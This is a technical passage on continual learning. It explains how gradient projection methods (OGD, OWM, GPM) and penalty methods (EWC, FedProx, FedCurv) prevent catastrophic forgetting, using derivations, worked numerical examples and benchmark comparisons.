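The Lagrangian has one multiplier per column, collected in a vector μ:

𝓛(g̃, μ) = ½‖g − g̃‖² − μᵀMᵀg̃

Setting the derivative with respect to g̃ to zero gives g̃ = g + Mμ. An equality may have to push g̃ in either direction, so the multipliers can have either sign, and complementary slackness no longer matters. Substituting into the constraint gives Mᵀg + μ = 0, so μ = −Mᵀg and:

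g̃ = g − MMᵀg = (I − MMᵀ)g

MMᵀg is the part of g that lies in the protected subspace. The formula needs no conflict test or quadratic program, however many directions M contains. As with GEM, the new loss falls at a rate of ‖g̃‖² to first order. If g lies entirely in the protected subspace, g̃ is zero and the network takes no step. *Semantic Projection for Continual Self-Evolution of Language Agents* (2026) describes this as the compatible outcome.

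With a single protected direction, this is A-GEM's formula, applied even when the gradients agree. For example, if g = (3, 1) and the old loss gradient is (1, −1), A-GEM keeps g unchanged, while the equality constraint changes it to (2, 2). The old loss then stops falling, and the new loss falls at a rate of 8 instead of 10.

Holding outputs fixed has the same drawback, which is why Lopez-Paz and Ranzato decided against it for GEM. *Beyond Not-Forgetting* (2022) objects that such methods treat every update for a new task as interference, and Störk also notes that unconditional projection rules out positive backward transfer. This matters more when performance on the old task could still improve a lot. GEM's positive backward transfer on rotated MNIST came after a single pass over each task, when there was probably plenty of room for improvement.

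### Orthogonal gradient descent

An old task with n examples and c classes has n × c output gradients, which is far too many to store. Farajtabar and colleagues keep only the gradient of the correct class's logit, and only for 200 examples per task in their main experiments. The procedure is:

1. Train on the first task as usual.
2. At the end of each task, compute the output gradient u for each chosen example at the weights the network has just reached.
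3. Subtract from u its projection onto every vector already in the store, and add what remains to the store. This is the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which makes the stored vectors perpendicular.
4. On later tasks, subtract from each new gradient g its projection onto every stored vector v, and use the result for the update:

g̃ = g − Σ_v (⟨g, v⟩ / ⟨v, v⟩) v

Once the stored vectors have length one, this is (I − MMᵀ)g.

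The method doesn't work without Gram–Schmidt. Let the output gradients be (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and let g = (2, 3, 1). Gram–Schmidt turns the second output gradient into (0, 1, 0), and the projected gradient is (0, 0, 1), which is perpendicular to both output gradients. Subtracting g's projections onto the original two vectors would instead give (−2.5, 0.5, 1). Its inner product with (1, 0, 0) is −2.5, compared with 2 for g, so it would change the first output more than g would.

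In the paper's two-task test on rotated MNIST, accuracy on the first task after training on the second was 76.4% with 20 stored gradients, 82.9% with 200 and 87.1% with 2,000. The paper describes 200 as sufficient, but using 2,000 raised accuracy by another four points. Storing gradients of the *average* logit worked much worse, reaching only 77.7% with 2,000. This makes sense because the probabilities depend only on differences between logits. Adding the same amount to all ten logits changes their average but not the probabilities, so constraining the average doesn't protect anything the prediction depends on.

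OGD stores gradients instead of examples, but this doesn't save memory. Each gradient has one entry per weight. The network in these experiments had about 89,000 weights, so a gradient took up more than 100 times as much space as an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels. The memory needed also grows with every task, and *FOGO* (2026) calls the storage and computation prohibitive for large models. In *SLE-FNO* (2026), which applied OGD to a network for modelling physical systems, storing full gradients exhausted the GPU's memory.

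More fundamentally, the stored gradients go out of date as the weights change. Consider a network with two weights in sequence, whose output on an old example is w₁w₂. Suppose training on the old task ends at (1, 1), where the output is 1 and its gradient is (1, 1). OGD then allows movement along (1, −1). At (1.1, 0.9) the output is 0.99, almost unchanged, but at (1.5, 0.5) it is 0.75. The gradient there is (0.5, 1.5), but OGD still uses (1, 1) because it no longer has the example needed to recompute the gradient.

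OGD therefore relies on the weights staying close to where they were when it stored the gradients. Farajtabar and colleagues used a learning rate (step size) of 0.001 and report that larger ones made OGD worse, sometimes worse than A-GEM. But small steps can still add up to a long journey. When Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, ran OGD on ten permuted MNIST tasks, its backward transfer was −0.06 after one pass over each task and −0.14 after five. (There is a theorem that OGD forgets nothing, but it assumes that the output gradients stay constant during training.)

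### From output gradients to layer inputs

*Learning in the Null Space* (2026) distinguishes methods that protect old gradients, such as OGD, from methods that protect the inputs to each layer, such as GPM. Protecting the inputs works because the gradient of a layer's weights lies in the span of that layer's inputs.

A layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, and passes Wx through a fixed nonlinear function to the next layer. Let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to Wx. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the weights is:

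∇_W L = δxᵀ

The gradient's entry in row i and column j is δ_i x_j, so every row is a multiple of x. For a batch of examples, the gradient is a sum of such terms, so every row lies in the span of the inputs (the set of all their weighted sums). The same holds for convolutional layers, where the inputs are the small image patches that the filter slides over.

If the rows of an update ΔW are perpendicular to an old input x, then ΔWx = 0, so (W + ΔW)x = Wx and the layer's output on x doesn't change.

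Layer inputs can stay useful for longer than output gradients. For any one layer, the gradient of a network output has the form bxᵀ, where x is the layer's input and b depends on the weights of all the later layers. OGD stores bxᵀ, which goes out of date when those later weights change. Keeping the layer's weight updates orthogonal to x makes them orthogonal to bxᵀ for every possible b.

Protecting the inputs leaves less freedom to change the weights than OGD does. In the two-weight network above, each weight has only one input, so protecting the inputs would freeze both weights, while OGD lets one rise as the other falls.

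### Orthogonal weights modification

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Continuous Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks*, collect a layer's old inputs as the columns of a matrix A and multiply the layer's gradient by:

P = I − A(AᵀA + αI)⁻¹Aᵀ

(This formula lacks the final transpose in the paper's main text but is correct in its methods section.) With α = 0 and linearly independent inputs, P is exactly I − MMᵀ. A small positive α stabilizes the inverse but, like the constant ε in the previous section, allows a little movement in the forbidden directions.

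OWM doesn't need to store A. Starting from P = I, it can add each input x as it arrives:

P ← P − Pxxᵀ P / (α + xᵀPx)

The size of P depends only on the number of inputs to the layer, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of tasks. Zeng and colleagues use the mean input of each batch in place of x, so they protect the layer's average response to a batch more directly than its response to each example.

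The largest experiments with OWM used a pre-trained network to extract features from images and trained only a classifier on top, one class at a time. Fixed features suit the method because the inputs to the protected layer can't drift. On the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large set of photographs, OWM reached 75.2% accuracy, compared with 78.3% for training on all classes together and 4.3% for sequential training without protection. On 3,755 handwritten Chinese characters, OWM reached 93.5%, compared with 97.5% for joint training and 35.9% for unprotected sequential training. When the feature extractor was trained on only 500 of the characters, accuracy on the rest was nearly 80%.

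The evidence on whole networks is contradictory. Saha and colleagues found that OWM reached only 50.9% accuracy on ten-task split CIFAR-100, with a backward transfer of −0.30, and concluded that it scales poorly to convolutional networks. But *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lists 68.9% and −0.02 for OWM on the same benchmark with a larger convolutional network. The poor result may be due more to the network or settings than to the method.

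### Gradient projection memory

GPM protects only the directions that matter most to old inputs, and finds them once per task. For each layer, the steps are:

1. After training on the first task, pass a random sample of its examples through the network and collect the layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix R. The samples contained 100 to 300 examples, depending on the benchmark.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition R = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions, and each has a singular value σ_i in the diagonal matrix Σ. The square σ_i² measures how much of the inputs' total squared length (their "energy") lies along that direction.
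3. Choose a threshold τ between 0 and 1, and find the smallest k for which the k largest values of σ_i² add up to at least τ times the total.
4. Store the first k columns of U as the basis M.
5. On the next task, replace the layer's gradient G with G − GMMᵀ at every step.
6. After that task, collect a new matrix R₂ from the new task's examples and remove the part that M already covers, leaving R₂ − MMᵀR₂. Decompose this remainder, and add its strongest directions to M until the old and new directions together hold at least a share τ of the energy in R₂.

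The sixth step repeats after every later task. Related tasks should need few new directions, because the basis already covers much of their inputs. Each basis vector is also only as long as the layer's input, instead of having an entry for every weight in the network. On permuted MNIST, GPM used about 400 times less memory than OGD.

### A worked layer

For example, suppose a layer has three inputs, one output and weights (1, 1, 1). The two old inputs, x₁ = (1, 2, 2) and x₂ = (3, 3, 0), give outputs of 5 and 6. One orthonormal basis for their span is (1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, 1, −2)/3. The only direction perpendicular to both inputs is (2, −2, 1)/3.

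A new example has the input (4, 0, 1) and a target of 14. The layer outputs 5, so under squared loss δ = 5 − 14 = −9, and the gradient is −9 × (4, 0, 1) = (−36, 0, −9). Removing the part in the span of the old inputs leaves (−18, 18, −9). With a step size of 1/9, the update adds (2, −2, 1) and the weights become (3, −1, 2). The outputs are now:

- on x₁: 3 − 2 + 4 = 5, as before;
- on x₂: 9 − 3 + 0 = 6, as before;
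- on the new input: 12 + 0 + 2 = 14, as required.

The old outputs would be unchanged at any step size, because the layer is linear. But the new input takes up the last free direction. Once GPM adds that direction to the basis, this layer can't learn anything more.

The threshold decides whether GPM keeps both old directions. The squared singular values of the two old inputs are about 23.6 and 3.4, so the stronger direction holds 87% of the energy. A threshold of 0.95 keeps both directions, while a threshold of 0.85 keeps only the stronger one. Here are the results when the step size is chosen each time to bring the new output exactly to its target:

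| Input | Before | No projection | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 5 | 8.2 | 4.0 | 5 |
| x₂ | 6 | 12.4 | 6.6 | 6 |
| New input | 5 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

The lower threshold still prevents most of the damage, but the old outputs are no longer exact.

### Why the guarantee weakens in deep networks

The guarantee can also hold for deep networks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) prove in *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning* that if every update to every layer is perpendicular to all of that layer's old inputs, the whole network's outputs on old data stay exactly the same. The first layer's outputs don't change, so the second layer receives the same inputs as before and its outputs don't change either, and so on to the last layer.

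The old inputs to a real layer usually have at least a small component in every direction, so exact protection would freeze the layer. Wang and colleagues therefore treat directions with very small singular values as free, and GPM's threshold has the same effect. In a version of ResNet-18 (a standard image network) trained on ImageNet, the directions they left free accounted for less than 5% of the sum of the singular values in every layer.

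Once updates can move along these weak directions, the first layer's outputs on old data change slightly. The second layer then receives inputs that its stored basis doesn't quite describe, so even a perfect projection there protects slightly wrong inputs. The second layer's own weak directions add more error. GPM can't recompute the basis because the old data is gone. Kong and colleagues argue that the interference also spoils later estimates of which directions are free. Combining the previous set of free directions with the new one, instead of using the new one alone, improved their backward transfer on 20-task split CIFAR-100 from −0.077 to −0.037.

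Updates to other parameters can also change the network's outputs on old inputs. Changing a bias, which adds a constant to a layer's output, would shift that output on every old input. Saha and colleagues used no biases, and after the first task they stopped training the parameters of batch normalisation, which rescales the activations. The basis also comes from a few hundred examples at most, so other old inputs may not lie entirely within its span.

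As with GEM, the choice of optimiser matters. Saha and colleagues used plain gradient descent, while Wang and colleagues used Adam but projected the step it computed. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning* that projecting the gradient before Adam uses it can partly undo the protection. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. Projection makes the gradient smaller in protected directions, so Adam divides by a smaller number there and scales the step back up.

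Hu and colleagues trained a language model with 256 million parameters on eight kinds of text in turn, removing up to half of the gradient's component in the protected directions. Their forgetting score fell from 12.6 without protection to 11.0 when Adam received only the projected gradient, and to 9.1 when Adam also received the original gradient and used it for scaling. In the Mistral experiments described earlier, projecting Adam's final step preserved very little, but those experiments constrained the average old loss, which offers no exact guarantee to preserve.

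### GPM's results

Saha and colleagues tested GPM on four sequences of image-classification tasks, with five runs of each. Permuted MNIST used a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units, which received no information about which task an image came from. In the other three sequences, the network received this information, and each task had its own output layer, which the projection did not apply to. Split miniImageNet divides 100 classes of photographs into 20 tasks. The "five datasets" sequence moves between quite different problems, including classifying photographs, house numbers, letters and clothing.

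The replay method in the comparison stored old examples in about as much memory as GPM could ever need. Joint training had access to all tasks at once. Backward transfer is in brackets:

| Benchmark | GPM | Replay | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST, 10 tasks | 93.9% (−0.03) | 87.2% (−0.11) | 96.7% |
| Split CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 72.5% (0.00) | 71.7% (−0.06) | 79.6% |
| Split miniImageNet, 20 tasks | 60.4% (0.00) | 58.9% (−0.07) | 69.5% |
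| Five datasets | 91.2% (−0.01) | 88.3% (−0.04) | 91.5% |

GPM forgot less than replay on every benchmark and was also more accurate, though only slightly so on split CIFAR-100. HAT, which learns which neurons to reserve for each task, came closest to GPM. It scored 72.1%, 59.8% and 91.3% on the last three benchmarks, and the gaps were small enough that variation between runs could explain them. GPM also trained quickly because it updates its bases only once per task. It took 770 seconds on split CIFAR-100, compared with 2,678 for A-GEM.

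GPM has not completely prevented forgetting in other networks. When Kong and colleagues ran it with ResNet-18, its backward transfer was −0.02 on ten-task split CIFAR-100 and −0.08 on the 20-task version. The 20-task result is still far better than the −0.66 of unprotected training, but the remaining forgetting is what one would expect if small errors build up over layers and tasks.

GPM had zero forgetting on split CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet, so forgetting can't explain why it finished seven to nine points below joint training. The network must have learned the tasks less well to begin with. Some of that gap may exist because joint training could learn from other tasks' examples, but GPM's bases also filled up quickly. In one run on permuted MNIST, the second layer's basis reached its maximum of 100 vectors after the sixth task, so that layer's weights couldn't change during the last four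 tasks. On split CIFAR-100, the third convolutional layer had used 473 of its 512 directions by the end. *LibContinual* (2025) notes the same limit on new learning in both GPM and Wang and colleagues' method.

GPM did much worse when the network had to distinguish classes from different tasks. When the network learned the MNIST digits one at a time and was then tested on all ten together, GPM reached 70.7% accuracy with a backward transfer of −0.26. A method that replayed artificially generated digits reached 81.8%, and Saha and colleagues concluded that some form of replay is probably unavoidable in this setting. Projection keeps the scores for old digits roughly unchanged, but it doesn't train the network to rank them against the scores for digits learned later.

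## Penalising change instead: elastic weight consolidation and proximal terms

Unlike projection, penalty methods don't forbid any update. They only make it costly to move the weights away from their old values.

The advantages of penalty methods are largely practical. GEM keeps old examples, and OGD keeps hundreds of gradients per task, each with as many entries as the network has weights. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the best-known penalty method, can store just two numbers per weight, its old value and an estimate of its importance, however many tasks the network has learned. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced EWC in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) as an alternative to replay, which has to store more examples as tasks accumulate. In *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026), Liu and Chang add that stored examples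 raise privacy concerns and may not represent the old data well. A penalty is also easy to add to existing training code because it is one extra term in the loss, and users can adjust its strength to trade performance on old tasks against performance on new ones.

In one special case, a penalty works as well as keeping all the old data. *Provable Continual Learning via Sketched Jacobian Approximations* (Heckel, 2021) considers models whose outputs are linear in their weights, trained with squared loss. The old loss is then exactly quadratic, so a penalty with the right curvature differs from it only by a constant, and training with that penalty gives the same result as training on the old and new data together. The projection methods described so far guarantee at most that the old loss won't rise.

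### Deriving elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues treat training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. If the old data D_old and the new data D_new are independent given the weights, Bayes' rule says:

log p(θ | D_old, D_new) = log p(D_new | θ) + log p(θ | D_old) − log p(D_new | D_old)

The left side is what training on everything would maximise. On the right, log p(D_new | θ) is minus the new loss, which the network can compute. The last term doesn't depend on θ. (Kirkpatrick and colleagues wrote it as log p(D_new), a slip that Huszár (2017) corrects in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* and that doesn't affect the method.) All the information about the old data is therefore in log p(θ | D_old), and EWC approximates this term in four steps:

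1. Assume that training on the old data ended at a minimum of −log p(θ | D_old), and call those weights θ₀. The gradient is zero there, so near θ₀ the function is roughly ½(θ − θ₀)ᵀH(θ − θ₀) plus a constant. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. This step is the Laplace approximation, which treats the distribution over weights as a Gaussian centred on θ₀.
2. Replace H with N times the Fisher information matrix F, where N is the number of old examples. The two are close if the network predicts the old data almost perfectly, and F requires only first derivatives.
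3. Keep only the diagonal of F, which has one entry F_i per weight. The full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights and, according to *Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a full Hessian for a modern network would take up terabytes at least.
4. Replace N with an adjustable strength λ.

The result is the EWC loss:

L_EWC(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ₀,i)²

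Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to springs that anchor the weights to their old values, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter most to the old task. They expect to find a good solution to the new task near the old values because a large network can usually solve a task with many different weight settings.

Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, gives the exact definition of the diagonal entries:

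F_i = E_x E_y [(∂ log p(y | x, θ) / ∂θ_i)²], evaluated at θ = θ₀

Here x is an old input, and y is a label sampled from the network's own predictions for x, not the label in the data. For each possible label, we take the derivative of its log-probability with respect to weight i and square it, then average the squares, weighted by the network's probabilities. If F_i is large, a small change in weight i would noticeably change the network's predictions on old data.

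With a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues add a separate penalty for each earlier task, centred on the weights reached at the end of that task. Huszár shows that this counts the first task twice. Suppose there is a single weight θ, with loss ½θ² on task A and ½(θ − 1)² on task B. With exact curvature, EWC finishes task B at θ = 0.5, the best compromise between the two. A penalty centred on 0.5 already accounts for task A, so adding another centred on 0 would move the combined centre to 0.25, in favour of task A. Huszár's version therefore adds up the curvatures and centres a single penalty on the latest weights. This also keeps memory use constant as tasks are added, since the method stores only the latest weights and a running sum of the importances.

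### FedProx: equal stiffness for every weight

A proximal term is the same penalty with all F_i equal. It needs no data from the old task because there are no importances to estimate.

Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, use this term in FedProx, a modification of federated averaging. In each round, client k minimises

L_k(θ) + (μ/2)‖θ − θ_server‖²

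where L_k is its own loss and θ_server is the shared model at the start of the round. The server then averages the clients' weights as usual.

Li and colleagues designed FedProx for networks whose clients differ in speed as well as in data. In standard federated averaging, every client is assigned the same number of local passes, and the server often drops clients that don't finish in time. FedProx uses their partial work instead, and the proximal term limits how far any client can drift, however many steps it takes. If μ is zero and all clients do the same amount of work, FedProx is ordinary federated averaging.

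The convergence proof rests on several assumptions:

- The clients are not too different. The average squared length of their gradients is at most B² times the squared length of the overall gradient. B is 1 if all clients have the same loss, and larger if they differ.
- Each client's loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a limited rate.
- μ is large enough to outweigh any downward curvature in the client's loss, so that each client has a convex problem to solve.
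- Each client shrinks the gradient of its penalised loss to a fraction γ of its starting length, with γB < 1.
- More than B² clients take part in each round.

If B is 3, each round needs at least ten clients, and each must cut its gradient to less than a third of its starting size. μ must also be large enough for the rest of the proof to work. The expected overall loss then falls in every round until the overall gradient is small. Li and colleagues note that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that their analysis doesn't show FedProx to be better than distributed gradient descent without local training. *On Convergence of FedProx* (2022) derives bounds that don't depend on B, but its proof assumes a limit on the size of the gradients instead.

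No finite B satisfies the bound at the best shared model if the clients' own gradients are nonzero there, because the overall gradient is zero. Li and colleagues assume the bound only where the overall gradient exceeds some threshold, and a lower threshold may require a larger μ. *FedSplit* (2020) shows that FedProx with a fixed μ generally converges to the wrong point unless the clients' losses share a minimum.

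For example, suppose two clients train a model with a single weight θ, and their losses are 4.5θ² and ½(θ − 1)². The best shared value is 0.1. If both clients minimise their penalised losses exactly in each round, FedProx settles at 0.36 with μ = 1 and at 0.107 with μ = 100. A larger μ brings the final value closer to the best one, but each round makes less progress.

### FedCurv: EWC between clients

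Shoham and colleagues carried the idea of importance over to federated learning with FedCurv, in which each client treats the other clients' data as the old task. Client s minimises

L_s(θ) + λ Σ_{j≠s} Σ_i F_{j,i} (θ_i − θ_{j,i})²

where θ_j and F_j are the weights and diagonal Fisher information that client j sent after the previous round. FedProx anchors every client to the shared model with equal stiffness. FedCurv anchors each client to the other clients' weights, and most firmly where those weights matter to the others.

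Clients don't need to receive each other's models to compute this penalty. Expanding the square shows that the server can send just two sums, Σ_j F_j and Σ_j F_jθ_j, from which each client subtracts its own contribution. Each sum is as long as the list of weights, so a round involves about three times as many numbers as federated averaging, as Casella, Esposito and colleagues (2023) note in *Benchmarking FedAvg and FedCurv for Image Classification Tasks*.

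The derivation of EWC assumes that earlier training reached a minimum, but clients rarely reach one in a single round. Shoham and colleagues therefore intended FedCurv for long local training. In their MNIST test with 50 local passes, FedCurv reached 90% accuracy in 9 rounds, compared with 22 for FedProx and 30 for federated averaging.

### Fixed strength and computed multipliers

Most of the difference between penalties and projection can be read off from what each method adds to the new gradient g before the network takes a step:

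| Method | Vector added to g | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Proximal term | μ(θ − θ₀) | μ, fixed in advance |
| EWC | λF(θ − θ₀) | λ, fixed in advance |
| A-GEM | λg_ref | λ, computed at each step; zero without conflict |
| OGD | −MMᵀg | cancels all of g in the protected subspace |

EWC and A-GEM are closely related. If the old loss is quadratic, with its minimum at θ₀ and diagonal curvature F, then the term F(θ − θ₀) in EWC's gradient equals g_ref. Both methods then add a multiple of the old gradient to the new one, and differ only in how they choose the multiple. On a real network, A-GEM computes g_ref at the current weights from stored examples, while EWC estimates it from the curvature at θ₀, and this estimate becomes less accurate as the weights move away from θ₀.

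EWC's fixed penalty strength can be a disadvantage when the tasks' gradients agree. Suppose training on the old task stopped early, and the new task moves the weights in a direction that also lowers the old loss. A-GEM's multiplier is zero, so both losses fall, but EWC still pulls the weights back towards θ₀. However, EWC's pull grows as the weights move away, whereas A-GEM does nothing to reverse an earlier rise in the old loss.

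Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, connects the two approaches more directly. Suppose new training should leave the loss on every old example unchanged. If the weights have moved by δ = θ − θ₀, the loss on example n has changed by about ⟨g_n, δ⟩, where g_n is that example's gradient at θ₀. An equality constraint would require each of these changes to be zero. Squaring them and averaging over examples gives a penalty instead:

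(λ/2) δᵀ(mean of g_n g_nᵀ)δ

For the usual classification loss, the matrix in the middle is the *empirical* Fisher information, which uses the labels in the data instead of labels drawn from the network's predictions. Most EWC implementations use some version of its diagonal. EWC therefore penalises the same kind of first-order change that an equality constraint would forbid.

A penalty has no effect on the first step, because its gradient is exactly zero at θ₀. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested networks after every update and found that accuracy on old tasks dropped sharply when a new task began, then partly recovered. They call this the stability gap. It occurred with EWC and also with GEM, which projects against a loss gradient that also starts near zero. OGD and GPM store directions that don't vanish at θ₀, so they restrict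 even the first update.

A more accurate penalty wouldn't by itself prevent the early drop in performance on old tasks. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) reports the same drop even when the network trains on all of the old data along with the new.

### A two-weight comparison

Consider a network with weights x and y, and these losses:

- old loss: ½(10x² + 0.1y²)
- new loss: ½((x − 1)² + (y − 1)²)

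Training on the old task has reached its minimum at (0, 0), and the new task pulls both weights towards 1. Moving x all the way would raise the old loss by 5, but moving y would raise it by only 0.05. The proximal term is centred on (0, 0) with μ = 1. EWC uses the exact curvatures, 10 and 0.1, with λ = 1. Projection protects the x direction, so only y can change. After training to convergence:

| Method | Final weights | Old loss | New loss | Sum |
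|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | (1, 1) | 5.05 | 0 | 5.05 |
| Proximal term | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.26 | 0.25 | 1.51 |
| EWC | (0.091, 0.909) | 0.083 | 0.417 | 0.50 |
| Projection | (0, 1) | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

The proximal term does badly because it penalises equal distances equally in every direction, while here a move along x raises the old loss 100 times as much as the same move along y. Tuning μ doesn't fix this. Raising it to about 6.8 would bring the old loss down to EWC's 0.083, but the new loss would rise to 0.76, compared with 0.417 for EWC.

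EWC minimises the sum of the two losses, as joint training would, because its penalty is identical to the old loss. Projection gives a slightly higher sum because it doesn't move x at all, although a small movement would help the new task more than it would hurt the old one. Projection does leave the old loss lower, which may be what the user wants.

With a step size of 0.1, EWC and A-GEM both begin with the same unprotected step to (0.1, 0.1), where the gradients g = (−0.9, −0.9) and g_ref = (1, 0.01) conflict. EWC adds g_ref once and gets (0.1, −0.89). A-GEM adds 0.909 times g_ref and gets (0.009, −0.891). EWC's next step moves x back towards zero faster and reduces the old loss, while A-GEM's leaves the old loss unchanged to first order. Both methods can stop only where g and a multiple of g_ref cancel, which happens at many points. EWC's λ determines which of these points it reaches,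 while A-GEM's stopping point depends on the path it takes.

EWC approaches projection if the penalty on x alone becomes very large. Let the penalty be ½kx², with no penalty on y. Training then ends at x = 1/(1 + k) and y = 1:

| k | x | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.413 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.0505 | 0.490 |
| no limit | 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The final row matches projection exactly. Projection reaches this result more easily, because a very stiff penalty makes gradient descent unstable unless the step size stays below 2/(1 + k). Above that limit, x overshoots by more with each step. Raising EWC's overall λ has a different effect because it also stiffens the penalty on y. With λ = 100, the old loss falls to 0.0004 but the new loss is 0.912, so the network has learned very little.

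### When the penalty misjudges the old loss

The comparison above favours EWC because it assumes a quadratic old loss, exact curvature and weights that don't interact. If the old loss were instead 5(x + y)², increasing x and decreasing y by the same amount would do no harm. The Hessian has a 10 in every position, but its diagonal shows only that x and y each matter. Suppose the new task pulls the weights towards (1, −1), where both losses are zero. Projection that protects the direction (1, 1) reaches that point. Diagonal EWC with λ = 1 stops at (0.091, −0.091), and the new loss falls only from 1 to 0.83. A smaller λ would help with this task, but would leave the old task poorly protected against a task that pulls towards (1, 1).

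Real networks do have such interactions. *Lifelong Learning with Sketched Structural Regularization* (2021) found that the diagonal is a poor approximation to the empirical Fisher matrix, and *Continual Learning With Quasi-Newton Methods* (2025) reports that it often captures only a small part of the information. Even so, Heckel found that EWC did almost as well as joint training on permuted MNIST, and that a carefully tuned equal-weight penalty was only about two points behind. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had found equal weighting too restrictive on the same benchmark. Heckel also proves that, for some simple classification problems, EWC is optimal with the right λ even when the diagonal approximation is poor, while for others its error rate is at least 1.5 times the best possible for every λ.

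One alternative to EWC is to keep more of the matrix. Heckel compresses the old output gradients into a smaller number of random combinations, called a sketch, and penalises weight changes along them. This worked where EWC failed, but it loses much of the memory advantage over storing old data. For the permuted MNIST network, which has 397,510 weights, a sketch of 100 combinations takes about 40 million numbers per task, while the whole MNIST training set contains only about 47 million pixel values.

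EWC also suffers from the problem that motivated OGD, which is that well-learned examples have tiny loss gradients. Consider a classifier with one weight w and two classes, in which the log-odds of the correct class are wx and its probability is p. The table gives the importance that one example assigns to w, divided by x²:

| Estimate | p = 0.5 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Fisher, p(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0.001 |
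| Empirical Fisher, (1 − p)² | 0.25 | 0.000001 |
| Logit reversal, p² | 0.25 | 0.998 |
| Improved EWC | 1 | 1 |

With the empirical Fisher, the example loses almost all its influence as the network becomes confident. The exact Fisher shrinks far less and equals the true curvature here, but the curvature at θ₀ is of little use for predicting what happens after a large move.

Liu and Chang respond with logit reversal, which flips the sign of the class scores while computing importance, so that confident correct predictions count most. Wiest's improved EWC measures how far an output moves towards a different loss, instead of how much the loss changes. This removes the effect of confidence (apart from a small stabilising constant) and works outside classification. On ImageNet-R, an image benchmark, its accuracy was two percentage points higher than EWC's.

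Van de Ven advises computing the Fisher information exactly, on fewer examples if necessary. Popular libraries instead square the combined gradient of a whole batch, which lets gradients from different examples cancel out. If two examples have gradients of 1 and −1 for some weight, the average of their squares is 1, but the square of their sum is 0. On split CIFAR-10, exact computation on just 500 examples gave 84.6% accuracy, compared with 83.4% for the batch method.

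The choice of computation also changes the right value of λ. On split MNIST, the batch method needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than exact computation did, so a λ copied from another paper may be useless. Chaudhry and colleagues describe penalty methods as rather sensitive to the strength of the penalty, and Casella and colleagues say that FedProx's μ needs careful tuning. Projection methods also have settings, such as GEM's margin and GPM's threshold, but these don't depend on the scale of an importance estimate.

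Tuning can't make a local approximation accurate far from θ₀. The review *Sustainable Federated Continual Learning for environmental monitoring* says that penalties break down as tasks become more misaligned. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting and only slightly impaired new learning on the milder shifts of permuted and rotated MNIST.

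## Tests on tasks in sequence: projection against penalties and replay

On image-classification tasks learned in sequence, networks trained with projection methods have usually forgotten less than those trained with EWC, though the early comparisons put EWC at a disadvantage. Training directly on stored examples often works better than using the same examples to constrain the gradient.

### GEM and A-GEM against EWC

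Lopez-Paz and Ranzato compared GEM with EWC on 20 rotated MNIST tasks of 1,000 training images each, using a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. The table gives average accuracy, with backward transfer in brackets:

| Passes per task | No protection | EWC | GEM | All tasks shuffled together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.53 (−0.08) | 0.55 (−0.19) | 0.86 (+0.05) | 0.83 |
| Two | 0.49 (−0.25) | 0.59 (−0.17) | 0.88 (+0.02) | 0.87 |
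| Five | 0.43 (−0.40) | 0.61 (−0.11) | 0.89 (−0.02) | 0.89 |

GEM did at least as well as the network that saw all the tasks shuffled together, and finished far ahead of EWC.

After one pass, EWC seems to have forgotten more than the unprotected network, but it had also learned more. Adding the accuracy lost to forgetting back to the final accuracy gives the average accuracy on each task just after training on it, which was about 0.61 without protection, 0.73 for EWC and 0.81 for GEM. The learning rates probably explain much of this, because a network that takes tiny steps learns little and so has little to forget. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato searched for the best rate for each method and chose 0.003 without protection, 0.01 for EWC and 0.1 for GEM.

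The same arithmetic splits GEM's lead over EWC into two parts. After one pass, GEM led by 0.31, and about 0.23 of that came from EWC's greater forgetting. After five passes, the lead was 0.28, but only about 0.09 came from forgetting. The rest came from EWC learning each task less well to begin with, as one would expect from a strong penalty.

Chaudhry and colleagues ran a larger test when they introduced A-GEM, with three tasks for tuning and a single pass over the other 17. GEM and A-GEM stored 250 examples per task on permuted MNIST and 65 on split CIFAR-100. The table includes the forgetting measure and the training time:

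| Method | Permuted MNIST: accuracy | Forgetting | Time | Split CIFAR-100: accuracy | Forgetting | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 47.9% | 0.51 | 186 s | 42.9% | 0.25 | 105 s |
| EWC | 68.3% | 0.29 | 403 s | 42.4% | 0.26 | 250 s |
| GEM | 89.5% | 0.06 | 3,442 s | 61.2% | 0.06 | 5,238 s |
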